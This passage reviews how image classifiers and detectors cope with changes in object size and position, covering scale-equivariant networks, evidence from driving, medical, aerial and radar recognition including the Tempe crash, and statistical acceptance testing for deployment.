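A network can also resize its filters instead of the image. Lindeberg proposed this in *Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (2020) and tested it on the same resized digits. The filters are derivatives of a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve whose width is σ. Applying such a filter has the same effect as blurring the image and then measuring how its brightness changes from place to place. First derivatives respond to edges, and second derivatives respond to lines and blobs.

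Let L be the image blurred with width σ, and let subscripts denote derivatives, so that L_x is the horizontal slope of the brightness. One layer computes

J = C₀ + σ(C₁L_x + C₂L_y) + ½σ²(C₃L_xx + 2C₄L_xy + C₅L_yy),

followed by ReLU. Training sets the weights C₀ to C₅, which stay the same for every σ.

The factors σ and σ² make the layer equivariant to changes in size. Suppose the blurred brightness rises from 0 to 1 over four pixels, a slope of 0.25. If the object doubles in size and σ doubles too, the rise takes eight pixels and the slope is 0.125. With σ = 1 before and σ = 2 after, σL_x is 0.25 both times. Second derivatives fall to a quarter, but σ² is four times as large, so their product is also unchanged. The wider filter therefore gives the same values on the larger object, spaced twice as far apart. ReLU preserves this property, as it does for shifts.

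The full network has several channels with the same weights but different starting widths, and it combines their outputs by taking the maximum or the average. It does no subsampling, so every channel processes the image at full resolution in every layer.

Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024), in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, tried the method on harder images than digits. They trained six-layer networks on clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10 photographs at their original size, then tested them on copies at nine sizes, from half to double the original. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, extended the design to 18 layers by adding skip connections, which add a block's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. They also tested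 this version on STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Images | Network | Accuracy at size 1 | Change at half size | Change at double size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 layers | about 93% | 4 to 7 points lower | almost none |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 layers | 85–86% | 8 to 10 points lower | 7 to 9 points lower |
| STL-10 | 18 layers | 88.2–89.5% | up to 9 to 11.5 points lower | none with a maximum over channels |

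The deeper network raised accuracy at size 1 to 94.3% on Fashion-MNIST and about 92% on CIFAR-10. On enlarged CIFAR-10 images, it was up to 12 points more accurate than the six-layer network. Perzanowski and Lindeberg attribute the drop in accuracy at half size mainly to sampling effects and lost detail.

The 2026 paper also tried a smooth version of the maximum, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the channels' scores. This was the most reliable choice across the three datasets. The average was more likely to need an extra channel for large objects, as expected from the invented scores above.

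The STL-10 results are probably better than they would be on unselected photographs. Perzanowski and Lindeberg removed about 10% of the images, including most that were blurry or poorly lit, or that showed the object far off-centre or largely hidden. But they also filled the space around smaller images with mirrored content, which may have lowered accuracy at half size for reasons unrelated to the network.

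### Comparisons with ordinary networks

The main control in both papers was a Gaussian derivative network with only one channel. Its accuracy fell quickly as the test size moved away from the training size, which shows that the additional channels provide the robustness. The rescaled tests used a single training size, so they do not show how a standard CNN would perform after training on resized images.

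The special filters need not reduce accuracy on images of ordinary size. On the original STL-10 images, the 18-layer network with one channel scored 89.4% with 2.1 million weights, while WideResNet, an ordinary CNN, scored 88.5% with 11 million.

The 2026 paper also compared the full network with DISCO, which resizes its filters differently. On CIFAR-10, a version of DISCO with about five times as many weights was nearly four points more accurate at size 1, but it fell behind once objects were about 1.4 times larger or smaller. Perzanowski and Lindeberg acknowledge that DISCO might do better with further tuning, so the comparison may favour their design.

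Altstidl and colleagues created the STIR benchmark to test several of these networks on the same images. Its traffic-sign and aerial parts contain objects between 17 and 64 pixels wide, placed at random in 64 × 64 images. Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained on one third of that size range at a time and tested on all of it. The accuracy of their 18-layer network varied less with object size than the accuracy of DISCO and two other leading designs. But they chose their network's number of weights for the best performance, whereas Altstidl and colleagues had given the other networks similar numbers of weights.

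### Scale-steerable and Fourier-layer networks

In a scale-steerable network, each filter is a weighted sum of fixed, smooth functions. To enlarge a filter, the network uses wider versions of the functions and keeps the learned weights. Gaussian derivative networks apply the same principle with one family of functions. *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* (2019) describes a well-known version, SESN, which takes the maximum over sizes before its final layers. The STIR comparison also included SESN, and a large version scored 91.5% on the original STL-10 images, three points more than WideResNet.

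Fourier-layer networks operate on the waves of different frequencies that make up an image. Ideal shrinking removes the finest waves and leaves the rest unchanged. If each wave in a layer's output depends only on input waves that are equally coarse or coarser, removing the finest waves before the layer gives the same result as removing them after it. The layer is then equivariant to shrinking, including the loss of detail. An ordinary ReLU breaks this rule because fine waves in its input affect coarse waves in its output, so the nonlinear steps also need a special design.

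### Do these networks beat resized training images?

Scale-channel networks have only a small advantage at sizes that the training data covers well. In Jansson and Lindeberg's experiment with 50,000 digits between sizes 1 and 4, averaging over channels raised accuracy within that range from 99.1% to 99.4%. The benefit was much larger outside the range, and the scale-channel networks also performed better than the CNN with fewer training images.

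Another test used digits scaled to between 30% and 100% of their original size, in both training and testing. In *Scale equivariance in CNNs with vector fields* (2018), making a three-layer CNN invariant to size lowered its error rate from 3.13% to 2.75%. A version that kept information about size in its intermediate layers reached 2.44%. These gains are useful, but the ordinary CNN was already about 97% accurate after training on digits across the same range of sizes.

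*Scale-Equivariant Deep Learning for 3D Data* (2023) shows the clearest advantage over augmentation. Its networks outlined tumours in brain scans and were evaluated by Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A scale-equivariant network trained without augmentation averaged 0.882, compared with 0.846 for an ordinary network trained with augmentation. The equivariant network's lead was larger with only a few training scans. However, individual scores varied by more than 0.1 around both averages, and outlining a tumour is a different task from classifying an image.

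Some studies compare a scale-equivariant network with a weak ordinary one. In *Deep Scale-spaces*, the equivariant networks beat their baselines, but the researchers had shrunk one baseline to match the new network's size and their computing resources, so it did worse than published versions. A builder should train both kinds of network on resized images and compare the scale-equivariant network with the best ordinary one that fits the same computing budget. The tests of SESN and those in *Scaling-Translation-Equivariant Networks* met part of this standard, because each network was trained both with and without resized images.

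### What resizing cannot fix

Enlarging the image of a distant object brings it to a size the network was trained on but adds no detail. All these networks process an 8-pixel person as a shrunken 79-pixel person, even though the face, hands and clothing may no longer be visible. Jansson and Lindeberg doubt that one kind of processing can handle the size differences of 100 times or more that occur in natural scenes. They expect recognition at very low resolution to need a different strategy.

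Size can also be a useful clue. If a camera hangs at a fixed height above a conveyor belt, two screws of the same shape but different lengths differ only in their size in the image, so a network that is fully invariant to size cannot tell them apart. The vector-field study measured this loss of information by having networks estimate how much each digit had shrunk. The typical error was 0.256 for the invariant network and 0.206 for the one that kept information about size. When size matters, a designer can give the final classifier the index of the channel that responded most strongly, or use an ordinary CNN trained on the sizes that occur in practice.

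Most of the evidence comes from small images with few classes. The digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 tests each have ten classes, and STL-10 provided only 7,000 training images. These tests do not show whether the networks would keep their advantage on a task like ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and photographs that already show objects at many sizes.

### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on how widely sizes vary, whether the training images cover them, and how much computation is available for each image.

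| Sizes in use | Method to try first | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| All objects larger or smaller by a similar factor | Change the input resolution, then fine-tune the last layers | In proportion to the number of input pixels |
| Up to an eightfold range, with plenty of training images | Random resizing over that range and slightly beyond | No increase |
| Up to an eightfold range, with few images or missing sizes | Scale-channel or Gaussian derivative network | About 7 to 9 channels |
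| Mostly larger than the objects in training | Pyramid of reduced copies | About 2 to 4 times one image |
| Much more than a tenfold range | Separate networks for near and far objects, and possibly a second camera with a longer lens | At least one run per network |

Training a network with many channels also takes longer. The 2026 paper reduced this time by training a single channel first, then copying its weights to all the channels and training them together. For the same total number of passes through the data, this often improved accuracy at small sizes. Builders with limited hardware can also train with channels a factor of 1.41 apart and add intermediate ones afterwards without further training. This brought only slight gains, however, and nearly doubles the computation needed to run the network.

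## Evidence from driving, medical and aerial recognition

In driving, medicine and aerial search, a recognition error can hurt someone. Tests in these fields are often harder to interpret than tests on digits or everyday photographs, because other things usually change along with an object's size. A distant pedestrian is more likely to be hidden behind something, and a new scanner changes colours as well as magnification. Many of the systems tested are detectors, which can fail to find an object at all, so their miss rates are not comparable to a classifier's error rate.

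Nearly all the evidence comes from tests on stored images or in simulation. Only two of the cases below, a fatal crash in Arizona and a search for a missing person, come from real incidents.

### Children and distant pedestrians

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images showing 19,524 adults and 591 children. They counted a person as missed if no predicted box overlapped the true one by more than half. The table shows four of the detectors and the average of all eight.

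| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average of eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |

All eight detectors missed significantly more children than adults. The gap averaged 22 percentage points by day and 25 at night, but only 20 overall. The overall gap is smaller because the detectors missed more people of every age at night, and only about 12% of the children appeared in night images, compared with 26% of the adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that detectors did worse on children.

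Size is a plausible reason the detectors missed more children, since Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to have smaller boxes. But children also made up only 3% of the labelled people, so the detectors may have trained on few of them, and children differ from adults in proportions and posture. A test could control for size by comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels, such as a 1 m child at 50 m and a 1.7 m adult at 85 m. If detectors still missed more of the children, size alone would not explain the difference.

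The study excluded everyone less than 50 pixels tall. *Descriptor* (2026), which documents a set of thermal images for driving research, calculates that a 1 m child at 50 m is 16.5 pixels tall on one of its cameras and 23.3 on another. The paper uses 50 m because a car at 100 km/h has to detect a pedestrian from at least that far away to brake in time. Other cameras would give different heights, but a minimum height in pixels can exclude children whom a fast car needs to detect.

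*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes judging detectors mainly on people close to the vehicle, instead of choosing test cases by pixel height and visibility. A person on a distant pavement matters less than one in front of the car. At high speed, however, a person in the car's lane can be small in the image and still in immediate danger, so it makes sense to group test cases by time to collision as well as by size.

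Miss rates by distance also partly measure how often something blocks the view. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. The largely hidden pedestrians were also further away, averaging 16.9 m compared with 13.2 m. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, found that hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the upper body or head. A size-response curve for pedestrians should therefore use only fully visible people, or show each level of visibility separately.

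*Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) compared people with models that answer questions about traffic scenes. In simulated scenes, most models became steadily worse at distinguishing colours as distance increased. People remained accurate, so the images still contained the necessary detail. On traffic signs, Qwen models stayed almost equally accurate up to 30 m, so the effect of distance depends on both the task and the model.

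### Small shifts in detectors

In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang measured how much a one-pixel shift can change a detector's results. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and placed each photograph at four positions on a black canvas, at most one pixel apart in each direction. They searched for the combinations of positions that gave the highest and lowest average precision over the whole dataset, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half.

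| Detector | Original score | Worst positions | Best positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 |

The gap between the best and worst positions is 5 to 8 points, about as large as the difference between the best and worst detectors. The true gap could be larger because Manfredi and Wang chose positions one image at a time instead of trying every combination. Average precision ranks the boxes from all images together, so the best position for one image depends on the others. A random shift would probably change the overall score very little.

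Larger shifts had a greater effect. On 100 images, RetinaNet's score ranged from 53.6 to 75.1 under shifts of up to 15 pixels, compared with 64.2 originally. Blurring before subsampling narrowed the one-pixel gap for Faster R-CNN from 6.4 to 4.6 points. For RetinaNet, the paper reports that the gap fell from 5.1 to 3.4, but the best and worst scores it gives, 58.6 and 51.4, are 7.2 points apart. On a stricter version of the score, the gap did narrow, from 2.2 to 1.4.

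Training on shifted images helps detectors as it helps classifiers. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) tested detectors on crops moved by up to 64 pixels in each direction. A detector trained on unshifted crops did well only near the original position, while one trained with the full range of random shifts did well throughout.

Systems that classify detected objects can also make the classifier less dependent on an exact box. The traffic-sign system in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) widens each box before a classifier chooses among 41 kinds of sign, which adds context and reduces the effect of small errors in the box. The system then combines the labels from successive frames in a confidence-weighted vote. Since a wider box makes the sign smaller in the classifier's input, the classifier should be trained on boxes widened by the same amount.

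### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first label in the table came from radar, and the rest came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

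| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
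| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. So each time the label of a woman walking across the road changed, the software treated her as an object that had just appeared. When she kept a label long enough to build up a new history of positions, the software predicted that she would move along the lane, not across it.

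A stable label might not have been enough to prevent the crash. The software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. If it had labelled her as a vehicle throughout, it might still have predicted that she would move along the lane, although a longer record of her positions might have outweighed the label. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

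Other design choices also limited braking. When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed not to brake hard if a collision was unavoidable. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement.

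The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. It did not attribute the label changes to sensitivity to changes in object position or size.

The sequence cannot establish such a cause either. Between 3.9 and 1.2 seconds before impact, the distance to the point of collision fell from 74 m to about 22 m, so the woman's height in a camera image would have more than tripled. But the car's view of her and the bicycle also changed, and the recorded labels came from lidar and radar, not from a camera classifier alone. Investigators have not publicly traced any accident to an image classifier's sensitivity to shifts or object size. To do so, they would need to replay the recorded images with small changes in position and size and check whether the error disappeared.

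The crash does show how unstable labels can affect later parts of a system. Losing an object for one frame can cause a similar problem. According to *Albireo* (2026), which describes a video detection system, a detector may lose an object when its size changes, and the object can then be missing from the output for several frames while the tracker confirms it again. The system keeps a confirmed object through up to two missed frames if the last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5. A builder can look for both problems by counting label changes and lost tracks in recorded video, then checking how they affect the predicted paths.

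### Magnification in tissue slides

Pathology laboratories digitise tissue slides with scanners that differ in how much tissue each pixel covers. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* gives about 0.50 micrometres per pixel for one scanner and 0.23 for another. A cell nucleus 10 micrometres wide would be about 20 pixels across in an image from the first scanner and 43 in an image from the second.

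*Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images* tested how magnification and choice of scanner affect a classifier that predicts whether a lung tumour has a mutation in EGFR, a gene that helps doctors choose a treatment. The researchers scanned 323 specimens on six scanners, using one scanner at two magnifications. The classifier made the same prediction at both magnifications in 92.9% of cases, so its predictions differed for about 23 specimens. Predictions from five of the six scanners agreed in 90.4% of cases. Scanning the slides twice at the same magnification would show how much of the disagreement comes from rescanning alone.

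Training at several magnifications can still leave gaps between them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studied pathology foundation models, large networks that developers adapt to many diagnostic tasks. These models often train at only four magnifications: 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 micrometres per pixel. The paper estimates how much useful training reaches a magnification y as

S(y) = ∫ p(x) K(x, y) dx.

Here p(x) is the share of training images at magnification x, and K(x, y) is how much they help at y. One version of K is the square of the smaller magnification value divided by the larger. With equal shares at the four standard values, the estimates at 0.5 and 0.75 are

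S(0.5) = ¼ (0.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.06) = 0.39

S(0.75) = ¼ (0.11 + 0.44 + 0.56 + 0.14) = 0.31.

The formula therefore predicts worse results at 0.75 micrometres per pixel, which lies between two training magnifications. Experiments with small vision transformers supported this prediction. Drawing training magnifications from the whole range raised accuracy between the standard values by up to four points, without lowering it at those values. This required no extra scanning, because software can simulate 0.75 micrometres per pixel from a slide scanned at 0.5 by cutting out a 336-pixel square and shrinking it to 224.

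Classifiers can often recognize coarser tissue images accurately if they are trained on them. *Benefits of high-magnification and color information in computational pathology*, a review, describes an experiment that simulated a weaker microscope lens. On one set of breast tissue images, classifiers retrained on the degraded images reached about 97% accuracy even with severe loss of detail, compared with 99% at full resolution. Classifiers that had not been trained on degraded images lost more accuracy.

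*A Shared-Backbone Approach for Multi-Task MedMNIST Classification* (2026) found that a mismatch in image preprocessing greatly lowered a CNN's combined score over 11 medical tasks. The researchers trained ConvNeXt-Tiny on 64-pixel images and tested it on 28-pixel images enlarged to 64. When they trained it on images that were also enlarged from 28 pixels, the combined score rose from 0.57 to 0.73, even though these training images contained less detail. The score rose from 0.54 to 0.91 on PathMNIST, but only from 0.34 to 0.40 on RetinaMNIST. Matching the preprocessing is therefore worth trying before replacing the network, although the benefit will vary by task.

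### X-rays, CT scans and skin images

The size of a structure in pixels can also vary between X-ray machines. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) used pneumonia images from two scanners with pixel spacings of 0.171 and 0.143, so the same structure is about 20% wider in pixels on the second scanner. The paper's method corrects differences in brightness, so a developer would need to resize the images separately to give every pixel the same physical width.

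Higher-resolution mammograms helped detectors find masses, especially small ones. Buyukdemirci and Saritas (2026), in *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection*, trained each of 18 detectors at six resolutions, from 512 × 416 to 1600 × 1280 pixels. The median score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.626 to 0.660 while the number of pixels increased 9.6 times. Because the detectors were trained separately for each resolution, the gain probably comes from the added detail rather than from a better match between training and test sizes.

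Results for lesions of a particular size are often uncertain. *Deep learning-based detection and classification of airway nodules on CT* reports that its detector found 67.8% of nodules between 4 and 6 mm and 77.2% of those between 8 and 15 mm. The difference is 9.4 percentage points, but the paper's confidence intervals imply a 95% range of roughly −1 to 20 points, so the test is too small to establish that this detector is worse at finding smaller nodules.

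Older tests of skin-lesion classifiers show that simple image changes can alter a diagnosis. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, flips, rotations and changes in brightness or contrast led to inconsistent predictions for 16 of 101 lesions. Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image did not improve one classifier's ability to separate melanomas from other lesions. In *Exploring dermoscopic structures for melanoma lesions' classification*, artificial changes, including rotation and zooming, switched the label between melanoma and benign in 3.5% to 12.2% of cases. Neither result isolates the effect of shifts or changes in size, so a clinic would still need to test small changes in framing separately.

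### Altitude and ground resolution

In aerial images, the ground sampling distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025) simulated a larger distance in the test images but not in the training images, and scores tended to fall for every model. *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?* (2025) argues that images with a smaller distance than the training images are easy to handle, because software can shrink them to the training resolution.

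Comparisons between existing datasets are less clear. *One Adapter, Every Resolution* (2026) grouped results by ground sampling distance for models that answer questions about aerial and satellite images. The table shows three of them.

| Ground per pixel | GeoLLaVA-8K | ScaleEarth | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 m | 58.0% | 59.2% | 46.6% |
| 0.5 to 2 m | 51.5% | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| 2 to 10 m | 46.0% | 55.6% | 51.3% |

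GeoLLaVA-8K scored 12 points lower on the coarsest images than on the finest, while Qwen3-VL-8B did worst on the finest. Each row uses images from a different source, so the places and objects differ as well as the resolution.

Simulation can vary altitude while keeping the objects the same. *TDBench* (2025) asked similar models whether particular objects were present in simulated views from 5 to 150 m. Accuracy generally fell with altitude. It peaked at 5 m for bicycles and motorcycles, but at 10 m for cars and 15 m for trucks and buses. This pattern suggests that the models do best when an object covers a certain share of the image.

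Detectors used on drones need to be tested at the altitudes where the drones will fly. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (Sarmah and Ranjan, 2026) reports near-total detection of people from 16 to 25 m. From 50 m, a person would appear half as large as from 25 m. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, reports that Cascade R-CNN performed 50% worse on a set of drone images than on ordinary photographs. The survey attributes such drops to altitude and camera differences, but a comparison between datasets cannot separate their effects.

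Good benchmark results may not carry over to a real search. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) recounts how Manzini and Murphy applied two programs to 18,759 frames from a search for a missing person. One was a person detector that had done well on a benchmark, and the other looked for anything unusual. Neither produced a useful lead. The detector missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people. The small size of people in the frames may have contributed, but so may vegetation and unfamiliar terrain.

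Aerial images also help test whether photographer's bias explains sensitivity to shifts, because their objects have no usual place in the frame. Manfredi and Wang retrained their three detectors on DOTA, a set of aerial images. The gap between the best and worst one-pixel shifts was 4.8 points for RetinaNet and 5.8 for each of the other two, compared with 5.1 to 8.1 on everyday photographs. The bias therefore seems to explain only a small part of the sensitivity.

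### Off-centre radar targets

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from radar echoes. *Deep Learning for Target Classification from SAR Imagery* (Furukawa, 2017) was an early test of how classifiers of these images handle off-centre targets. It used MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle, with each vehicle in the centre. Furukawa trained one ResNet-18 on central 96 × 96 crops and another on random crops that moved the vehicle by up to two pixels in each direction.

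| Training crops | Accuracy, centred | Accuracy, three pixels off-centre along one axis |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 98.75% | Below 90% |
| Random | 99.56% | About 98% |

Both networks did very well in an ordinary test, misclassifying 40 and 14 of 3,203 images. The difference between them was much clearer when the vehicles were off-centre, as they would be if an earlier step located them slightly wrongly. Training with shifts of up to two pixels also helped with shifts of three pixels.

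The networks could have reached these accuracies partly by using the background to classify some of the shifted images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) replaced the central 64 × 64 pixels of MSTAR's images with zeros in both training and testing. This removed the vehicle, but ConvNeXt-Small still identified its class 74.9% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. With only the central square visible, accuracy was 98.5%. Furukawa's 96-pixel crops also contained background around the vehicle, and a three-pixel shift leaves most of that background in view.

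Background clues can stop working when the location changes. Shaya trained networks on simple scenes from ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of radar images of 40 kinds of civilian vehicle, and tested them on cluttered scenes. Accuracy was 22.8% with the whole image visible and 30.8% with only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings visible. A stronger version of Furukawa's test would therefore move the vehicles within scenes that the network did not see in training.

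## Deciding whether the evidence supports deployment

A good test result supports deployment only at the sizes and positions the test covered, and only if errors there are rare enough for the harm they could do. The decision has six steps:

1. State the operating conditions, including the range of object sizes and positions in the network's input.
2. Divide that range into parts, such as four ranges of size in each of three areas of the frame.
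3. Set an error limit for each part, based on the harm that an error there could do.
4. Test each part on new images and compare the result with its limit.
5. If a part misses its limit, restrict the use or improve the classifier and test again.
6. Monitor the system in use, and retest it after any change that affects its images.

The first three steps should come before any testing, because someone who has seen the results can choose limits that the classifier already meets. ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, likewise requires developers to set thresholds before the assessment, justify any division into parts and test each part against its own threshold (ISO, 2025).

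### From harm to an error limit

Let N(g) be the number of people the system encounters in part g each year, q(g) the probability that an error there leads to an injury, and H(g) the number of injuries per year that its operators will tolerate from that part. The error limit is then

limit(g) = H(g) / [N(g) q(g)].

The table uses invented figures for a vehicle in a container port.

| Distance | People encountered per year | Errors that lead to an injury | Tolerated injuries per year | Error limit |
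|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 m | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 10 to 50 m | 20,000 | 1 in 200 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

The limit is stricter at short range because the vehicle has less time to correct an error. The value of q(g) is usually the hardest to estimate because it depends on what the rest of the system does after the classifier fails.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives a limit for a stop-sign detector in a similar way. The calculation starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and accounts for how many signs the vehicle will pass, how many video frames show each one, and how much distance the vehicle needs to stop. The resulting requirement is to detect signs correctly in 95% of the frames in which they are within 80 m.

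If developers count all frames together, a stop sign detector could meet a 5% limit on missed frames by missing one frame in 20 of every sign, or by missing one sign in 20 completely. The first might not affect the vehicle, but the second would make it drive past 5% of stop signs without stopping. For a system that sees each object many times, the limit should therefore cover missed objects as well as missed frames.

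Hawkins also requires the detector to keep its performance under various levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. This list doesn't include the sign's size or position in the image, so a builder who follows the example would need to add both.

### Why stability is not enough

A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly invariant but useless. Suppose a builder tests three classifiers on 1,000 images, 50 of which show a person, and then repeats the test with the images shifted one pixel in each of the eight directions.

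| Classifier | Accuracy | Consistency | Worst-case accuracy | People recognised at all nine positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which always answers "no person" | 95% | 100% | 95% | 0 of 50 |
| B | 98% | 97% | 80% | 30 of 50 |
| C | 96% | 99.5% | 94% | 45 of 50 |

Classifier A has the best consistency and even the best worst-case accuracy, because most of the images show no person. B has the best accuracy, but a small movement can make it miss many of the people. C is the best choice if a single missed person could cause harm.

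An acceptance test should set requirements for accuracy, consistency and worst-case accuracy, and apply them separately to each class where errors are dangerous. A robustness certificate can replace a search for harmful shifts, but only for the images it covers.

### How many trials each part needs

If a classifier's true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

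(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error, or 36,000 for 12 parts. Each of the 12 bounds then has its own 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all 12 at once, the builder needs about 5,500 error-free trials in each part, or 66,000 in total.

A test that allows no errors also rejects many good classifiers. The table shows how often a classifier with a true error rate of 0.02%, well within the limit, would pass each of three versions of the test.

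| Errors allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |

The builder has to choose the version in advance, because adding trials after each error until the result looks acceptable would make the bound too optimistic.

The trials must also be independent. Nine shifted copies of an image count as one trial, which fails if the classifier gets any of them wrong. 3,000 frames of the same person are not 3,000 trials. If the builder uses the errors to improve the classifier, those images become development data, and the next acceptance test needs new images. Hawkins recommends that people who did not develop the model create the final test set.

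### Errors that flicker and errors that last

Many systems combine a classifier's answers over several video frames. How much this helps depends on whether the errors change as the object moves.

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s takes 2.5 seconds to go from 100 m to 50 m from a standing person. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a person 1.7 m tall grows from 17 to 34 pixels in the image. If the person stands 2 m to one side of the camera's path, they also move 20 pixels across the image. At 10 frames per second, the camera records 25 images over this distance.

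Suppose the classifier fails to recognise the person in 10% of frames, and that these errors come and go as the person moves because they depend on how the person lines up with the network's sampling grid. If errors in different frames are independent, a majority vote over five frames is wrong 0.9% of the time, and a vote over 25 frames is wrong less than once in a million. In practice, errors in neighbouring frames are often related, so voting would help less than this.

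Now suppose the classifier never recognises 10% of people while they are between 17 and 34 pixels tall, but always recognises the others. It is still wrong in 10% of frames. Voting across frames doesn't help it recognise the people it misses, because it gives the same wrong answer in every frame for the full 2.5 seconds.

By then, the vehicle cannot stop in time. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 5 m/s², it needs

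20 × 1 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 60 m.

If it first recognises the person at 50 m, it will still be moving at 10 m/s when it reaches them.

A frame-by-frame test cannot distinguish these two classifiers. The builder should instead record complete approaches, each with a different person, and count an approach as a failure if the system has not recognised the person by the distance at which it must brake. Voting over five frames also takes 0.4 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 8 m.

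The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes a related property called reachability, which is whether a sequence of inputs and actions can lead a system into a particular state, such as a collision. The draft warns that statistical tests can miss some sequences that lead to such a state.

### Restricting use

If the classifier meets its limit only within 50 m, the operator can reduce the vehicle's speed. At 15 m/s, with the same reaction time and braking, the vehicle stops in 37.5 m. That leaves 12.5 m, or about 0.8 seconds, to recognise the person, which is enough for a vote over five frames.

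A restriction should depend on something the system can measure even when the classifier fails. A rule such as "slow down when a person is less than 34 pixels tall" does not work if the system never detects the person. Restrictions based on speed limits, permitted roads or independent distance sensors do not depend on that detection.

According to Hawkins, developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 must tell the team responsible for the larger system about any part of the input range where the AI fails to meet its safety requirements. That team can then add a restriction or another safeguard.

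### What standards and law ask for

The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but its specification or performance is inadequate. A pedestrian classifier's specification is inadequate if it leaves out people 17 pixels tall, and its performance is inadequate if the specification includes them but the classifier misses them. The standard applies to emergency braking and to driving automation from level 1 to level 5, but not to hardware faults or cyberattacks.

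ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) extends this approach to AI. It states that the variety of uses and the pace of change make it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. Developers must instead build an assurance argument, a structured case that their particular system is safe enough. For a classifier, the evidence would include the results for each object size and position.

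Two general standards on neural networks are more relevant. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023), which covers mathematical proofs of robustness, gives as examples a face-recognition domain limited to faces of at least 40 × 40 pixels and a proof that a classifier gives a car the same label under every rotation within five degrees. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 mentions invariance to rotations and symmetries. These are illustrations, not requirements for every classifier.

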